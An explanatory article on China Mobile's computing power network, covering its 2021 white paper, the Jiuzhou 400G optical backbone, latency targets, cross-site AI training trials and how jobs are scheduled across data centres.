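# China Mobile's computing power network

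## What China Mobile set out to build in 2021

China Mobile is the largest of China's three state-controlled telecoms operators, with about a billion mobile customers. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, but its state-owned parent held about 68.8% of them at the end of 2025. In November 2021 the company announced that it would run its network and data centres across China as a single system and sell computing the way a utility sells water or electricity. The plan, which it calls the computing power network (算力网络), has three main parts: an optical network that links the data centres, central software that assigns jobs to computers, and centres full of AI chips.

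China Mobile had good reason to look for something new to sell, because by 2021 almost everyone in China who wanted a mobile phone had one. The chapter headings of GSMA's *2022 中国移动经济发展* (2022), a survey of the Chinese market by the operators' trade body, include slowing user growth, a market close to saturation and levelling revenue growth. Meanwhile, the three operators' combined cloud revenue rose 86% in 2020, and growth reached 95% over the first nine months of 2021, according to industry ministry figures in Light Reading's *China's telcos join race for computing supremacy*. The state was also promoting computing. In July 2021 the same ministry made computing capacity a main measure of data-centre development for the first time, as 黄 reported in *加速建设算力网络 全面开启算力时代* (2022). Before that, the usual measure was the number of server racks.

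### The white paper

China Mobile published its *Computing Power Network White Paper* at its annual partners' conference in Guangzhou, which opened on 1 November 2021. According to GSMA, the chairman, Yang Jie, said in his speech there that the new network, 5G and a set of shared software platforms would be the infrastructure for the company's future services. Two technical white papers followed. *算力网络技术研究* (刘, 王 and colleagues, 2024), a study led by China Mobile's research institute, describes one as setting out ten directions for technical work and the other as a design for the end state, in which computing and the network have merged.

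The company's definition has changed little since. It describes a computing power network as a new kind of information infrastructure with computing at its centre and the network as its foundation. The infrastructure combines eight elements into one service: AI, blockchain, cloud, data, network, edge computing (small computer sites close to users), terminals such as phones and cameras, and security. China Mobile's sustainability report for 2022 gave each element a role. Cloud, edge and terminals supply the computing, and the network connects them to users. Data and AI go into the "brain" that allocates resources, and blockchain is meant to make trades in computing trustworthy. The list covers most of what a telecoms operator was likely to be researching in 2021.

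The four aims are more informative:

- Computing everywhere (算力泛在): machines at every level, from very large data centres down to equipment rooms in a town.
- Computing and network growing together (算网共生): the company plans its data centres and the lines between them jointly.
- Intelligent orchestration (智能编排): central software, the Computing Network Brain, picks the machines and the route for a job.
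- Integrated service (一体服务): the customer connects at one point and gets a single product, ready to use.

*CFN Overview & Use Case Exploration* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) summarises the white paper's three-layer architecture. (Half of the overview's twelve contributors worked for China Mobile.) The bottom layer contains the computers and the network itself. The orchestration layer above it contains the Brain, and the service layer on top deals with customers.

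China Mobile also laid out three stages of development, which its 2022 report calls "ubiquitous and integrated", "converged and unified" and "endogenous integration". Guo and colleagues treat the existing practice of coordinating clouds with networks as the starting point. In the middle stage, one piece of software presumably schedules both network and computing equipment, which remain separate. In the last stage, as 刘 and colleagues describe it, the same device both forwards data and computes on it, and the system splits a single request among many different machines. The 2022 report gives no dates for the stages, so it is hard to hold the company to them. China Telecom had published a very similar sequence of coordination, convergence and integration a year earlier, in November 2020. In August 2024, 刘 and colleagues still judged the whole field to be in its starting phase and in need of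 breakthroughs in measuring computing power, detecting where it is available and routing work to it.

### Testing the utility comparison

In its report for 2023, China Mobile promised access to any type of computing from any location "as easily as turning on a tap". The company wants computing to work like electricity, where customers pay for what they use and don't need to know which power station supplies it.

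Part of the comparison with power grids holds up well. Grids save money because customers whose demand peaks at different hours can share the same generators. Demand for computing also varies by time of day. Zhao, Lei and Wei, in *Survey of Computing Power Network*, give the example of video surveillance in an office building, which has a great deal to analyse by day and almost nothing at night. Chinese data centres also had spare capacity to share. 刘 and colleagues put their utilisation rate at only about 50% in 2020, when the centres already used about 2.7% of the country's electricity.

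Engineers rate a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), the number of calculations it can do each second on numbers with a fractional part. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) FLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS (10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS). The rating also depends on the precision of the numbers. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, which is accurate enough for much AI work. The same chip usually does far fewer calculations a second on the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulation, so an EFLOPS at FP16 takes much less hardware than an EFLOPS at 64 bits. TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025* puts the company's capacity at 92.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing (智算), the Chinese term for computing on AI accelerator chips.

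All of these are ratings of top speed, like the kilowatts of a generator, but a utility bills in kilowatt-hours. At least one Chinese firm, the computing company 九章云极, has tried to create an equivalent of the kilowatt-hour for computing. Its chairman, Fang Lei, told 王 and 杨 (2026), in *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*, that one unit is 312 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second) for one hour, and that the company charges 18 yuan for it. That comes to about 1.1 million trillion calculations, a quantity that can be billed. But 312 TFLOPS is also the rated FP16 speed of Nvidia's A100 chip, so in practice the unit is an hour of an A100 or its nominal equivalent.

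Two chips with the same nominal rating can take quite different times to do the same job, because memory, the links between chips and software quality all affect the result. A program written for Nvidia's chips may also need substantial rework before it runs on Huawei's. A kilowatt-hour, by contrast, does the same work whether it comes from a dam or a coal plant. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that computing, unlike electricity, had no simple unit, and that sellers still mostly counted virtual machines and containers, which are packages of computing of no fixed size.

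Computing also differs from electricity in that a job often needs its data nearby. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a dedicated line of 10 gigabits a second takes more than nine days. Distance also delays every exchange. China Mobile's target for network latency, the delay before data arrives, is about 20 milliseconds nationwide, 5 within a province and 1 within a city. Zhao and colleagues put the requirement for virtual reality at 10 milliseconds, so even if the company met its target, a headset could not rely on just any machine in the country.

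The government's timetable also suggests that computing is not yet interchangeable. *算力互联互通行动计划*, an official action plan for interconnecting computing, calls for a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules by 2026 and for basic nationwide interconnection of public computing by 2028. The comparison to a tap is fair for some work, such as film rendering or backup storage, where the customer can wait and the software is standard, but for most other jobs it describes a goal.

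### How it differs from an ordinary cloud service

Many companies already rent out computers over a network. A customer of an ordinary cloud service chooses a provider, and usually a region and type of machine, then arranges the network connection. Zhao and colleagues find that existing schemes for coordinating clouds with networks also select the cloud before the connection.

In a computing power network, each pool of computers reports its available capacity to the network's control system, which decides where traffic goes. The control system can then compare machines and routes together. It might skip the nearest data centre because its processors are busy, or a large idle one because the line to it is congested.

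Guo and colleagues would also change what the customer buys. Cloud companies sell processors, storage and bandwidth by quantity. In the ideal version of the new service, the customer only describes a task, such as video surveillance near a certain school, and the operator chooses the site, software, machines and connection. They acknowledge that this involves no new basic technology and call it more of an innovation in management and business models.

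Zhao and colleagues concede that there is little difference between the two approaches when there is only one network provider and one cloud provider to choose from. A customer who uses China Mobile's lines to reach China Mobile's own cloud is close to that situation, so the plan adds something for that customer only if the software evaluates machines and routes together. The larger gain depends on connecting computers that belong to others. China Mobile said in its 2022 report that it was working to connect outside cloud providers, AI centres and supercomputers.

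### Who had the idea first

The concept of a computing power network predates 2021. Zhao and colleagues trace the first paper on it to September 2019. A draft standard followed that October, and a China Unicom white paper that November. In September 2021, two months before the Guangzhou conference, ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecoms agency, issued Y.2501, its first recommendation on the subject. China Telecom, China Unicom and Huawei led that work. China Mobile nonetheless says in its reports for 2022 and 2023 that it proposed the concept in 2021, and a text carried by China Daily (2024) credits the company with pioneering it. These claims are wrong, or at best true only of the company's own version.

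Zhao, Lei and Wei all worked for China Telecom, so they had an interest in this account. But *Computing Power Network* (2022), another survey, also dates the proposal to 2019, and 刘 and colleagues, in work led by China Mobile's institute, credit the Chinese communications industry as a whole. China Mobile's researchers worked on a closely related idea before the white paper. In June 2021 three of them published *Architecture and Key Technologies for Computing-Aware Networking*, on networks that can sense the state of the computers attached to them. The company also led work on an international standard for such networks at ITU-T that year.

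The rival versions differ in emphasis. Y.2501 defines a network that spreads information about computing, storage and network resources through its control system and uses that information to allocate them well. China Telecom's definition stresses frequent trading of resources among many owners. China Mobile's puts computing at the centre and describes a whole infrastructure. The intended uses also differ. ITU-T's *Computing power network* (2021), the text of Y.2501, groups its scenarios under low latency and high mobility, such as a moving car that needs a nearby computer throughout its journey. China Mobile kept such uses in its plan but tied the plan to a national policy of sending work to distant computers, which is close to the opposite.

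### East Data West Computing and the map of sites

That policy is East Data West Computing (东数西算). The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning body, and three other central agencies outlined it in May 2021 and launched it in full in February 2022. It steers new data centres towards eight hub regions. Four surround very large cities: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Chengdu-Chongqing, and the Greater Bay Area, which takes in Hong Kong, Macao and the nearby cities of Guangdong. The other four are Inner Mongolia in the north, Ningxia and Gansu in the north-west, and Guizhou in the south-west. Most demand for computing comes from the eastern cities, where land and power are expensive. The western regions have more space and cheaper electricity, much of it from wind, sun or water. Some, such as Guizhou, also have a cool climate that cuts the cost of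 cooling. The planners also wanted to draw investment west. Work that can tolerate delay, such as backup and offline analysis, was to move first.

China Mobile did not have to start from nothing. Its layout in 2020 was "3+3+X": three main regional centres in the east, three inter-provincial ones at Hohhot, Harbin and Guiyang, and China Mobile counted provincial centres and smaller service nodes in the X. Hohhot is in Inner Mongolia and Guiyang in Guizhou, so the company already had major sites in two of the future western hubs. By the end of 2021 the formula was "4+3+X", with more than 400,000 racks available to outside customers, according to China Mobile's report for that year. In 2022 it became "4+N+31+X", which the company was still using in its report for 2024. Its explanation of the formula changed within a year:

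| Part | Report for 2022 | Report for 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The four focal regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Yangtze River Delta, Greater Bay Area, Chengdu-Chongqing | High-availability clusters in the same four regions |
| N | Very large data centres planned within the ten data-centre clusters of the national hubs | Low-cost clusters in the western hubs, plus central nodes in key provinces |
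| 31 | Very large data centres planned for each province | Pools of the company's cloud service across all 31 provinces |
| X | City-level data centres and equipment rooms | Edge computing nodes in cities and towns |

Most of these changes are small, but the one in the third row is substantial. A very large data centre takes up one or more buildings, while a cloud pool can be a few rows of servers in a building the company has owned for years. The "31" in the later reports is therefore not evidence that China Mobile has built a very large data centre in every province.

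## The Jiuzhou optical network between eastern users and western data centres

Many of China Mobile's customers are more than a thousand kilometres from its data centres in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and the other western hubs. The company designed the Jiuzhou optical network (九州算力光网) to connect them. Its name comes from "nine provinces", an old term for China. A national backbone connects the hubs, and provincial and city networks extend it to customers. In its white paper on Jiuzhou, China Mobile planned to install 400G equipment at the major hubs first and then along the backbone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China Mobile to deploy 400G QPSK by the end of 2023* (2023). 400G means a single wavelength of light carries 400 gigabits a second (Gb/s).

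### How one fibre carries 32 terabits a second

A fibre can carry many signals at once if each uses a slightly different wavelength. Equipment at one end combines the signals, and filters at the other end separate them. In a case study of China Mobile's backbone, Huawei's brochure *全系列400G/800G解决方案* lists 80 wavelengths at 400 Gb/s each, for a total of 32 terabits a second (Tb/s) per fibre. The previous generation carried 8 Tb/s, with 100 Gb/s on each wavelength.

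Light fades as it travels, so operators place amplifiers along the route, typically every 60 to 80 km. Each amplifier boosts the noise along with the signal and adds some of its own. Before the noise makes the bits unreadable, the operator has to install regenerators, which convert the light to electricity, recover the bits and send them on with a fresh laser. Every wavelength needs its own regenerator, so a full fibre needs 80 in each direction at every regeneration site.

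China Mobile avoids most of this expense with a signal format called quadrature phase shift keying (QPSK). The transmitter shifts the light wave to one of four positions in its cycle, each of which represents two bits. It does this separately for two polarisations, the directions in which the wave vibrates, so each symbol carries four bits. At 130 billion symbols a second (130 gigabaud), the signal carries 520 Gb/s. About 400 Gb/s of that is customers' data, and most of the rest is error correction.

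The main alternative, 16QAM, has sixteen states instead of four, so it carries twice as many bits per symbol and can use slower electronics. But the states are closer together, so it takes less noise to cause errors. Li Han, a director at China Mobile's research institute, said in 2023 that the company had mainly studied 16QAM formats from 2018 to 2021. It turned to QPSK in 2022, when 130-gigabaud modules appeared. Li planned to use QPSK on the backbone and 16QAM in cities, where distances are short and cost matters more.

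Faster symbols take up more spectrum. Older 100G systems usually gave each wavelength 50 gigahertz, so 80 wavelengths fitted into 4 terahertz of the C-band, the range in which fibre loses least light. The 400G system needs 150 gigahertz per wavelength, or 12 terahertz for the same number of wavelengths. China Mobile uses 6 terahertz of a widened C-band and 6 of the neighbouring L-band. Fibre capacity has therefore quadrupled mainly because the system uses three times as much spectrum. Each gigahertz carries only about a third more data than before.

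At least one short route now uses a third band. *Chinese team builds first commercial ‘3-lane highway’ in optical fibre* (Kong, 2026) reports on a 35 km link between computing sites in Qingdao that adds the S-band to the other two.

China Mobile has also tested wavelengths faster than 400 Gb/s, but its 400G tests reached five or six times as far. Its researchers sent 800 Gb/s over 1,100 km in a test with Huawei and the fibre maker YOFC, according to Fibre Systems' *Researchers demo 1,100km transmission of 800G*. Xinhua's *中国移动光传输技术试验实现新突破* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company and its partners sent 1.6 Tb/s on one wavelength over 960 km of ordinary fibre. That test ran at 230 gigabaud, at which QPSK could carry at most 920 Gb/s, so it must have used a denser modulation format.

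### Switching light without converting it

A wavelength from Zhejiang to Guizhou passes through several other cities. If the nodes there switch traffic electronically, each has to convert the light to electricity, read the signal and transmit it again as light. An optical cross-connect (OXC) avoids these steps by using switches that spread incoming light by wavelength, as a prism does, and steer each wavelength into the right outgoing fibre. The model that ZTE supplied for China Mobile's first field test can connect up to 32 directions. Since an OXC doesn't read the bits, it can also handle signals of different speeds.

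An OXC leaves the noise in the signal, however, and generally needs the same wavelength to be free on every section of the route. It also can't divide a wavelength among customers, so China Mobile pairs it with optical transport network (OTN) equipment, which electronically packs many smaller streams into one 400G signal.

Both layers also help restore service after a cable break. The electronic layer switches to a reserve path within 50 milliseconds, while the optical layer searches for a new route to replace the lost one, according to *算力时代全光网架构研究报告* (2024), a study by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Even in that time, a 400G wavelength loses about 20 gigabits of data.

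### From field tests to a national backbone

China Mobile tried 400G on existing cables before it bought the equipment in bulk. In March 2023 it and ZTE tested a 2,808 km route through Zhejiang, Jiangxi, Hunan and Guizhou, with 45 amplified sections averaging about 62 km. The longest transmission without regeneration was 5,616 km, according to TelecomDrive's *China Mobile, ZTE launch pilot of 400G QPSK*. That is exactly twice the route's length, so the engineers presumably sent the signal there and back.

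In June 2023 a test with Huawei reached 6,028 km. According to *中国移动即将官宣:自主研发的全球首条400G全光省级骨干网正式商用* (cyberms, 2024), an article posted on a Chinese hardware forum, the test ran between Ningbo, on the east coast, and Gui'an in Guizhou, and the distance was two-way. If so, the route was about 3,000 km long. Either result leaves a comfortable margin on an east–west route. Operators need that margin because fibre ages and every repair adds a little loss.

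China Mobile began the first large purchase that autumn, inviting bids for 1,910 OTN devices and 11,190 line ports at 400G, for a total of about 3.63 billion yuan. *400G全光骨干网拉开商用序幕* (张, 2023) reported that it was the first time a Chinese operator had bought such equipment centrally. The industry hoped that 400G would bring the cost per bit down to 60% of the cost at 100G.

A wavelength needs a port at each end, so the 11,190 ports China Mobile was buying are enough for 5,595 wavelengths. That would fill about 70 fibre links with 80 wavelengths each, while Huawei puts the total length of the network's links at more than 190,000 km. The 32 Tb/s figure is therefore what a fibre can carry once China Mobile has installed ports for all 80 wavelengths, not the capacity in service on a given route.

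The first link, from Beijing to Inner Mongolia, opened in March 2024. China Mobile planned to connect all eight hubs by mid-2024, according to a ZTE announcement in Signal Integrity Journal. ZTE also claimed that the new backbone used 65% less energy per bit than the old one and cut delay on the main links by 20%. According to a Huawei account in Total Telecom, the project included more than 1,900 devices in 135 cities, which closely matches the purchase.

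China Mobile's *2025 Sustainability Report* describes the backbone as complete, covering the eight hubs and over 135 cities. The equipment orders and the two suppliers' accounts make this claim credible, though all come from companies with a stake in the project. Coverage means only that the backbone reaches a city, and the network beyond that point may be older. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, China Mobile's provincial backbone still ran mainly at 200G in June 2026, with 400G between the three largest cities, according to the promotional article *湖北移动“灵伴算网”亮相2026 MWC 上海，打造运营商级算网融合服务新范式* (2026).

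More capacity will probably be necessary. CAICT found in 2024 that hubs were each planning for over 100 Tb/s of outgoing traffic, and that the Qingpu site in Shanghai had already installed more than 300 Tb/s. In June 2026 the industry ministry called for faster construction of 400G and 800G backbones and better routes between eastern, central and western hubs (Yicai, *工信部：加快建设400Gbps/800Gbps等骨干传输网络，优化东中西部国家枢纽节点之间网络传输通道*, 2026).

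### What the latency figures measure

Light in ordinary fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, because glass slows it to two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Crossing 2,000 km therefore takes 10 ms each way, or 20 ms for a request and its answer, and better switches or lasers cannot reduce that delay.

The government's latency targets overlap with China Mobile's tiers of 20, 5 and 1 ms. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, sets limits of 1 ms between important computing sites in a city and 5 ms between those within a hub. Between hubs, it allows up to 1.5 times the theoretical latency, presumably the time light would need to travel the shortest distance.

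Neither the company nor the ministry specifies whether these figures are one-way or round-trip. CAICT defines the city tier's 1 ms as the one-way delay, with a round trip under 2 ms. The nationwide figure is probably one-way too. Hohhot and Guangzhou are almost 2,000 km apart in a straight line, so a round trip would take nearly 20 ms even through a straight cable with no equipment on it, and real cables are longer because they follow roads and railways. ZTE and Huawei both claim less than 20 ms between hubs, which is plausible for hubs this far apart only as a one-way delay.

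In August 2026, China Mobile reported that the measured average latency between nodes of its computing network had fallen below 12 ms, down 5.5% on a year earlier (*2026 Interim Results*, 2026). The company again doesn't say whether the figure is one-way, which would correspond to at most 2,400 km of fibre, or round-trip, which would correspond to at most 1,200 km. It also doesn't list the nodes included, and adding more sites close to one another would lower the average. The result is compatible with the 20 ms target but can't confirm that it has been met, because some routes could still exceed 20 ms.

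The evidence for the city tier is uneven. By mid-2024 the three operators had reported more than a hundred city networks that met the 1 ms target, but CAICT noted that these differed greatly in radius and in the share of access points they included. In Hubei, China Mobile claims full coverage within 1 ms; the government requires at least 70%. It also advertises tiers of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 ms, with the last reaching all eight hubs. Hubei is in the middle of the country, so most coastal provinces couldn't reach all eight hubs within 10 ms.

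Hollow-core fibre could lower the physical limit on latency because it guides light through air, where light travels about 50% faster than in glass. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers send world-record bidirectional data transmission over 626 miles* describes a test over about 1,000 km that cut latency by 30%. Using this fibre on the backbone would mean replacing the cables, whereas 400G runs on the existing ones.

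### Moving data and training models between sites

Customers with large datasets need high capacity more than low latency. A petabyte is 8 million gigabits, so it takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, to send on one 400G wavelength. Few customers need a whole wavelength all month, but operators have traditionally leased lines by the month or year. Under those terms, a customer with one petabyte to move gains little from the new backbone. CAICT describes trials in which operators set up a fast connection within minutes and charge by the hour or by the volume of data.

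Training an AI model across several sites is much harder than copying files. Developers have reason to try it because one site may not have enough power, cooling or space, according to NVIDIA's guidance on the method. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites have to combine their gradients, the updates each has calculated for the model's parameters.

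For a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the gradients total 140 GB. Sending them over one 400G wavelength takes 2.8 seconds. A distance of 2,000 km adds only 0.01 seconds, so capacity is the main obstacle. The sites must exchange gradients at every training step, often hundreds of thousands of times. If the chips compute for ten seconds per step, the exchange adds 28% to the training time unless it partly overlaps with the computing. Using all 80 wavelengths would cut the exchange to 0.035 seconds, but one customer would then occupy an entire fibre in each direction. Within a data centre, a single AI chip may have its own 400 Gb/s connection.

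Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead. One site holds the first layers and another the later ones, and they exchange only the intermediate results at the boundary. If the model represents each token (a word or part of one) with 8,192 numbers of 16 bits, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 67 MB, which takes 1.3 ms to send. One training step includes many passages, so the total can still be large, but the chips can process one passage while the previous one is travelling. When the data arrive late, the chips sit idle during gaps called bubbles. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) tested an improved schedule on Huawei's Ascend chips that reduced the share of time lost to bubbles by up to about 79%.

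China Mobile has tested this method in Wuhan with Huawei. The team put 16 AI chips at a simulated customer's site and 48 in the company's computing centre, 240 km away by fibre, and connected them at 800 Gb/s. The test used a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Developing Telecoms' *China Mobile completes first test of remote storage and computing via HIC-OTN* puts the efficiency at over 99% of a single cluster's. The customer's raw data stayed on its own site, and only intermediate results crossed the network.

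The test also covered line failures. Standard OTN equipment interrupts the signal for about 50 ms when it switches to a reserve path. The new equipment, which China Mobile calls HIC-OTN, switched without interrupting the signal or losing data. This matters because training software usually saves its progress only every few hours. CAICT says a network fault can force a run back to the last save, and so calls for links that work 99.9999% of the time, which allows about half a minute of failure a year.

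An efficiency of 99% is impressive, but 64 chips is a very small cluster. Fully training a model of that size on them would take years, so the team presumably measured only the speed of some training steps. The distance is also modest. A signal takes 1.2 ms to travel 240 km one way, compared with 10 ms for 2,000 km. A capacity of 800 Gb/s for 64 chips is 12.5 Gb/s per chip. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 10,000 would need 125 Tb/s, or about four full fibres in each direction. CAICT's own planning estimate for clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips is 10 to 200 Tb/s.

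China Telecom has trained at a larger scale, though across half the distance. According to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*, it trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips over 120 km of installed fibre, at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single site. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and Li, 2026) describes its system as the first production deployment of training across data centres.

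China Mobile is still developing equipment to connect AI centres. In March 2026 it showed a prototype router with a throughput of 115.2 Tb/s, according to GMT8 Press' *China Mobile releases original smart interconnected technology and the world's first prototype* (2026). The two operators' trials make training between neighbouring cities look practical, but they are weak evidence for training between Shanghai and Guizhou.

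### Do western sites suit AI?

A single western site could train a whole model without any of these exchanges, and the planners of East Data West Computing hoped for such work. In 2022 the east had 80% of China's computing, while the west had 70% of the country's renewable energy.

*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* (2026), by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, disputes that AI has followed this plan. It cites CAICT data in which the top three provinces for AI chips are Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all on the coast. It argues that new capacity has mostly gone to cheaper land on the outskirts of the big eastern cities, as it does in other countries.

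Irene and Nick's ranking also counts against their suggestion that western centres serve the sparse local population. Guizhou is fourth and Inner Mongolia fifth, ahead of Shanghai, Zhejiang and Beijing, and local demand can hardly explain why two relatively poor provinces have more chips than the country's richest cities. The plan seems to have worked in these two western hubs but to have done much less for Gansu and Ningxia, neither of which is in the top ten.

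Their point about cost is stronger. The National Development and Reform Commission justified the policy partly by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the chips and the building. Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk colleague, estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI data centre over three years. On that estimate, halving the price of power would save about 2.5% of the total, and a small loss of efficiency or a few months' delay could cancel out the saving.

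Grid capacity matters as well as the price of power, and a connection that can supply a very large site may be easier to get in the west. CAICT put the power demand of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 197 megawatts. China Mobile now plans data parks of a gigawatt, about five times as much, according to Huanqiu's *夯实算力底座拓展智能应用 2026移动云大会助力AI产业高质量发展* (2026).

Irene and Nick also cite latency, which they say makes many eastern companies reluctant to move their work. How much it matters depends on the job. CAICT lists limits for several uses, and at 200 km per millisecond each limit implies a maximum length of fibre:

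| Use | Limit on delay | Maximum fibre if one-way | Maximum fibre if round trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise control of machine tools | 1 ms | 200 km | 100 km |
| Cloud gaming in 8K | 10 ms | 2,000 km | 1,000 km |
| Interactive virtual reality in 8K | 15 ms | 3,000 km | 1,500 km |
| Digital twin of a factory | 30 ms | 6,000 km | 3,000 km |
| Smart speaker | 150 ms | 30,000 km | 15,000 km |

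Switches and the computing itself also take time, so the real distances are shorter. Machine control has to stay in or near the factory, and it's doubtful whether a western hub could serve gaming or virtual reality. A chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer, so its user wouldn't notice another 20 ms. The delay adds up for an AI agent that makes many requests in sequence. A hundred requests to a service 2,000 km away add two seconds.

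Rendering can also tolerate the distance. ZTE and China Mobile have demonstrated a service that sends live video from a camera in the east to a western computing site, which adds virtual scenery and returns the result for broadcast. Training at a single site suits the western data centres even better, because the customer sends the data once and the chips exchange gradients within the building.

Latency is therefore a poor reason to keep AI training or most chatbots in the east. Irene and Nick have better evidence on staff and equipment. A 2021 industry survey found that 87.5% of China's data-centre specialists were in the north, east and south of the country. In March 2026 a newspaper under the industry ministry reported that some western hubs still consisted mainly of ordinary servers. Faster optical links can't turn those servers into AI capacity.

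## How work is assigned to computers across the network

A fast line to a western data centre is useful only if there is a way to decide which jobs to send there. China Mobile has worked on two designs for this. In one, the Computing Network Brain (算网大脑) decides centrally where each job runs. In the other, network equipment picks a destination for each request as it arrives.

### From request to bill

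Suppose a company in Shanghai wants 64 AI chips for two days, to adapt a language model to 20 terabytes of its own records. Before anyone can assign the job to machines, their owners have to describe them in common terms. The company needs to know who made the chips, how much memory they have and what software runs on them, as well as their rating in PFLOPS. CAICT launched a national platform for this in July 2024, which registers computing resources under standard identifiers and tests them, according to cnfin.com's *算力互联公共服务平台发布，数字经济产业再添助力* (2024).

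The sites then have to report how much capacity is free. The queue for a site's chips can change every second, even though the number of chips rarely changes. CAICT's platform is meant to show buyers how much of each provider's capacity is in use at that moment.

Next, the customer states its needs. Zhang Huawei, product manager for China Mobile's scheduling platform, says where a task runs depends on urgency, budget and chip requirements (People's Government of Hunan Province, *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network*, 2026, reprinted from People's Daily Online). The location of the data also affects where the task runs.

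The software can now rule out unsuitable sites and compare the rest. Suppose a Shanghai site has no free chips for 12 hours, so the job would finish there after 60. A Guizhou site has free chips now, but the data would take about 4.4 hours to get there at 10 Gb/s, so the job would finish after 52.4 hours. On a 1 Gb/s line, the transfer alone would take 44 hours and the job would finish much sooner in Shanghai, but a scheduler that considered only chip availability would still choose Guizhou.

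Finally, the platform reserves the chips and the network line, starts the program and meters its use, typically in chip-hours. If another company owns the machines, the platform must also divide the payment and keep records that both sides accept. Anhui province, west of Shanghai, opened a public platform in August 2026 that includes pricing, settlement and traceable records, according to 凤凰网安徽's *安徽词元公共服务平台正式发布，汇聚7.1万P算力* (2026).

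### Central software or the network itself

The Brain, which reached version 3.0 in 2025, suits jobs like the one from Shanghai. A job that runs for two days can wait a minute for a decision, and central software can base that decision on data from the whole country, including prices and next week's reservations.

A request that needs an answer within 20 milliseconds leaves no time to consult a controller in a distant city. *Architecture and Key Technologies for Computing-Aware Networking*, a 2021 paper by China Mobile researchers, proposed that the network itself should take into account the state of the computers as well as its own when assigning work. The idea went to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet and in 2023 approved a working group on it called computing-aware traffic steering (CATS).

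*A Framework for Computing-Aware Traffic Steering (CATS)*, by Li of Huawei, Du of China Mobile and colleagues (2026), describes the mechanism for assigning requests. All copies of a service, such as face recognition, share one identifier wherever they run. Software agents at the sites collect data on the load on each copy, and other agents measure delay and congestion in the network. Both report to a path selector. When a request arrives, the router at the entrance to the network recognises the identifier, adds an outer header to the packets and sends them to the exit router chosen by the selector. The exit router removes the header and delivers the packets.

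The routers in between need no changes, and an operator can upgrade the entrance routers a few at a time. This partly addresses the huge cost of upgrading network equipment, which *Computing Power Network* identifies as the weakness of the whole approach.

The two designs overlap because the path selector can be inside each entrance router or in a central controller. Li and colleagues also allow a mixture in which routers share facts that rarely change, such as what a site can do, and a controller collects data on loads, which change quickly.

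But CATS can't start a job. It only chooses among copies of a service that are already running. *Computing-Aware Traffic Steering (CATS) Problem Statement, Use Cases, and Requirements* (Yao, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) places the decision about where to install those copies outside CATS's scope, so an operator with a complete CATS network would still need something like the Brain. CATS also works only within a single provider. Li and colleagues leave the case of several providers out of scope, which excludes connecting other companies' computers.

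The standards are still incomplete. According to the IETF's *Computing-Aware Traffic Steering (cats)* page, the framework and the requirements came out in October 2026 as RFC 10053 and RFC 10054. Both are "Informational", so they describe a problem and a design but don't set a standard for equipment makers. The documents on metrics, the data model and maintenance are still drafts. The metrics matter most for combining equipment from different makers, because routers can compare two sites only if both calculate load scores the same way.

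China Electronics News's *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术* (2025) reported China Mobile's claim, in April 2025, to have achieved an IETF international standard and a first computing-aware router. The router may well have existed, but the claim about the standard was premature because the first CATS RFCs were still eighteen months away.

### Why the nearest site can be the wrong one

In a hypothetical case, an edge site is 2 ms away and has a 30 ms queue, while a provincial site is 5 ms away and has an 8 ms queue. If both take equally long to process a request, the edge site adds 34 ms (2 there, 30 waiting, 2 back) and the provincial site adds 18 ms, so routing by distance alone would pick the slower site.

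Yao and colleagues give an example with more evenly matched options, a virtual-reality service that must respond within 20 ms. The headset uses 9.4 ms of that.

| Site | Computing delay | Network delay | Total with headset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: light load, busy line | 4 ms | 9 ms | 22.4 ms |
| 2: heavy load, quiet line | 10 ms | 4 ms | 23.4 ms |
| 3: normal load, normal line | 5 ms | 5 ms | 19.4 ms |

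The fastest computer is at site 1 and the fastest line leads to site 2, but only site 3 meets the limit.

Few services have timing requirements this tight. The People's Daily article describes a hospital in Jingzhou, Hubei, where an AI system gives a first reading of a CT scan in under 10 seconds, and it credits China Mobile's low-latency network. But a few milliseconds matter as little for this as for a chatbot, and upload speed and the wait for chips presumably matter much more. For this kind of work, the scheduler mainly needs data on which sites are busy, and that data can be a second or so old.

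When many routers act on the same outdated load report, they can overload one site while another stands idle. Suppose an edge site and a provincial site can each finish 1,000 requests a second, 1,500 requests arrive every second, and the routers get load reports once a second. The first report makes the provincial site look better, so every router sends its requests there. A second later, that site has a backlog of about 500 requests, or half a second of waiting, while the edge site has cleared its queue and is idle. The next report makes the edge site look better, so all the traffic moves there and a backlog builds up at that site instead. The two sites together have a third more capacity than they need, and sending 750 requests a second to each would have kept both queues short.

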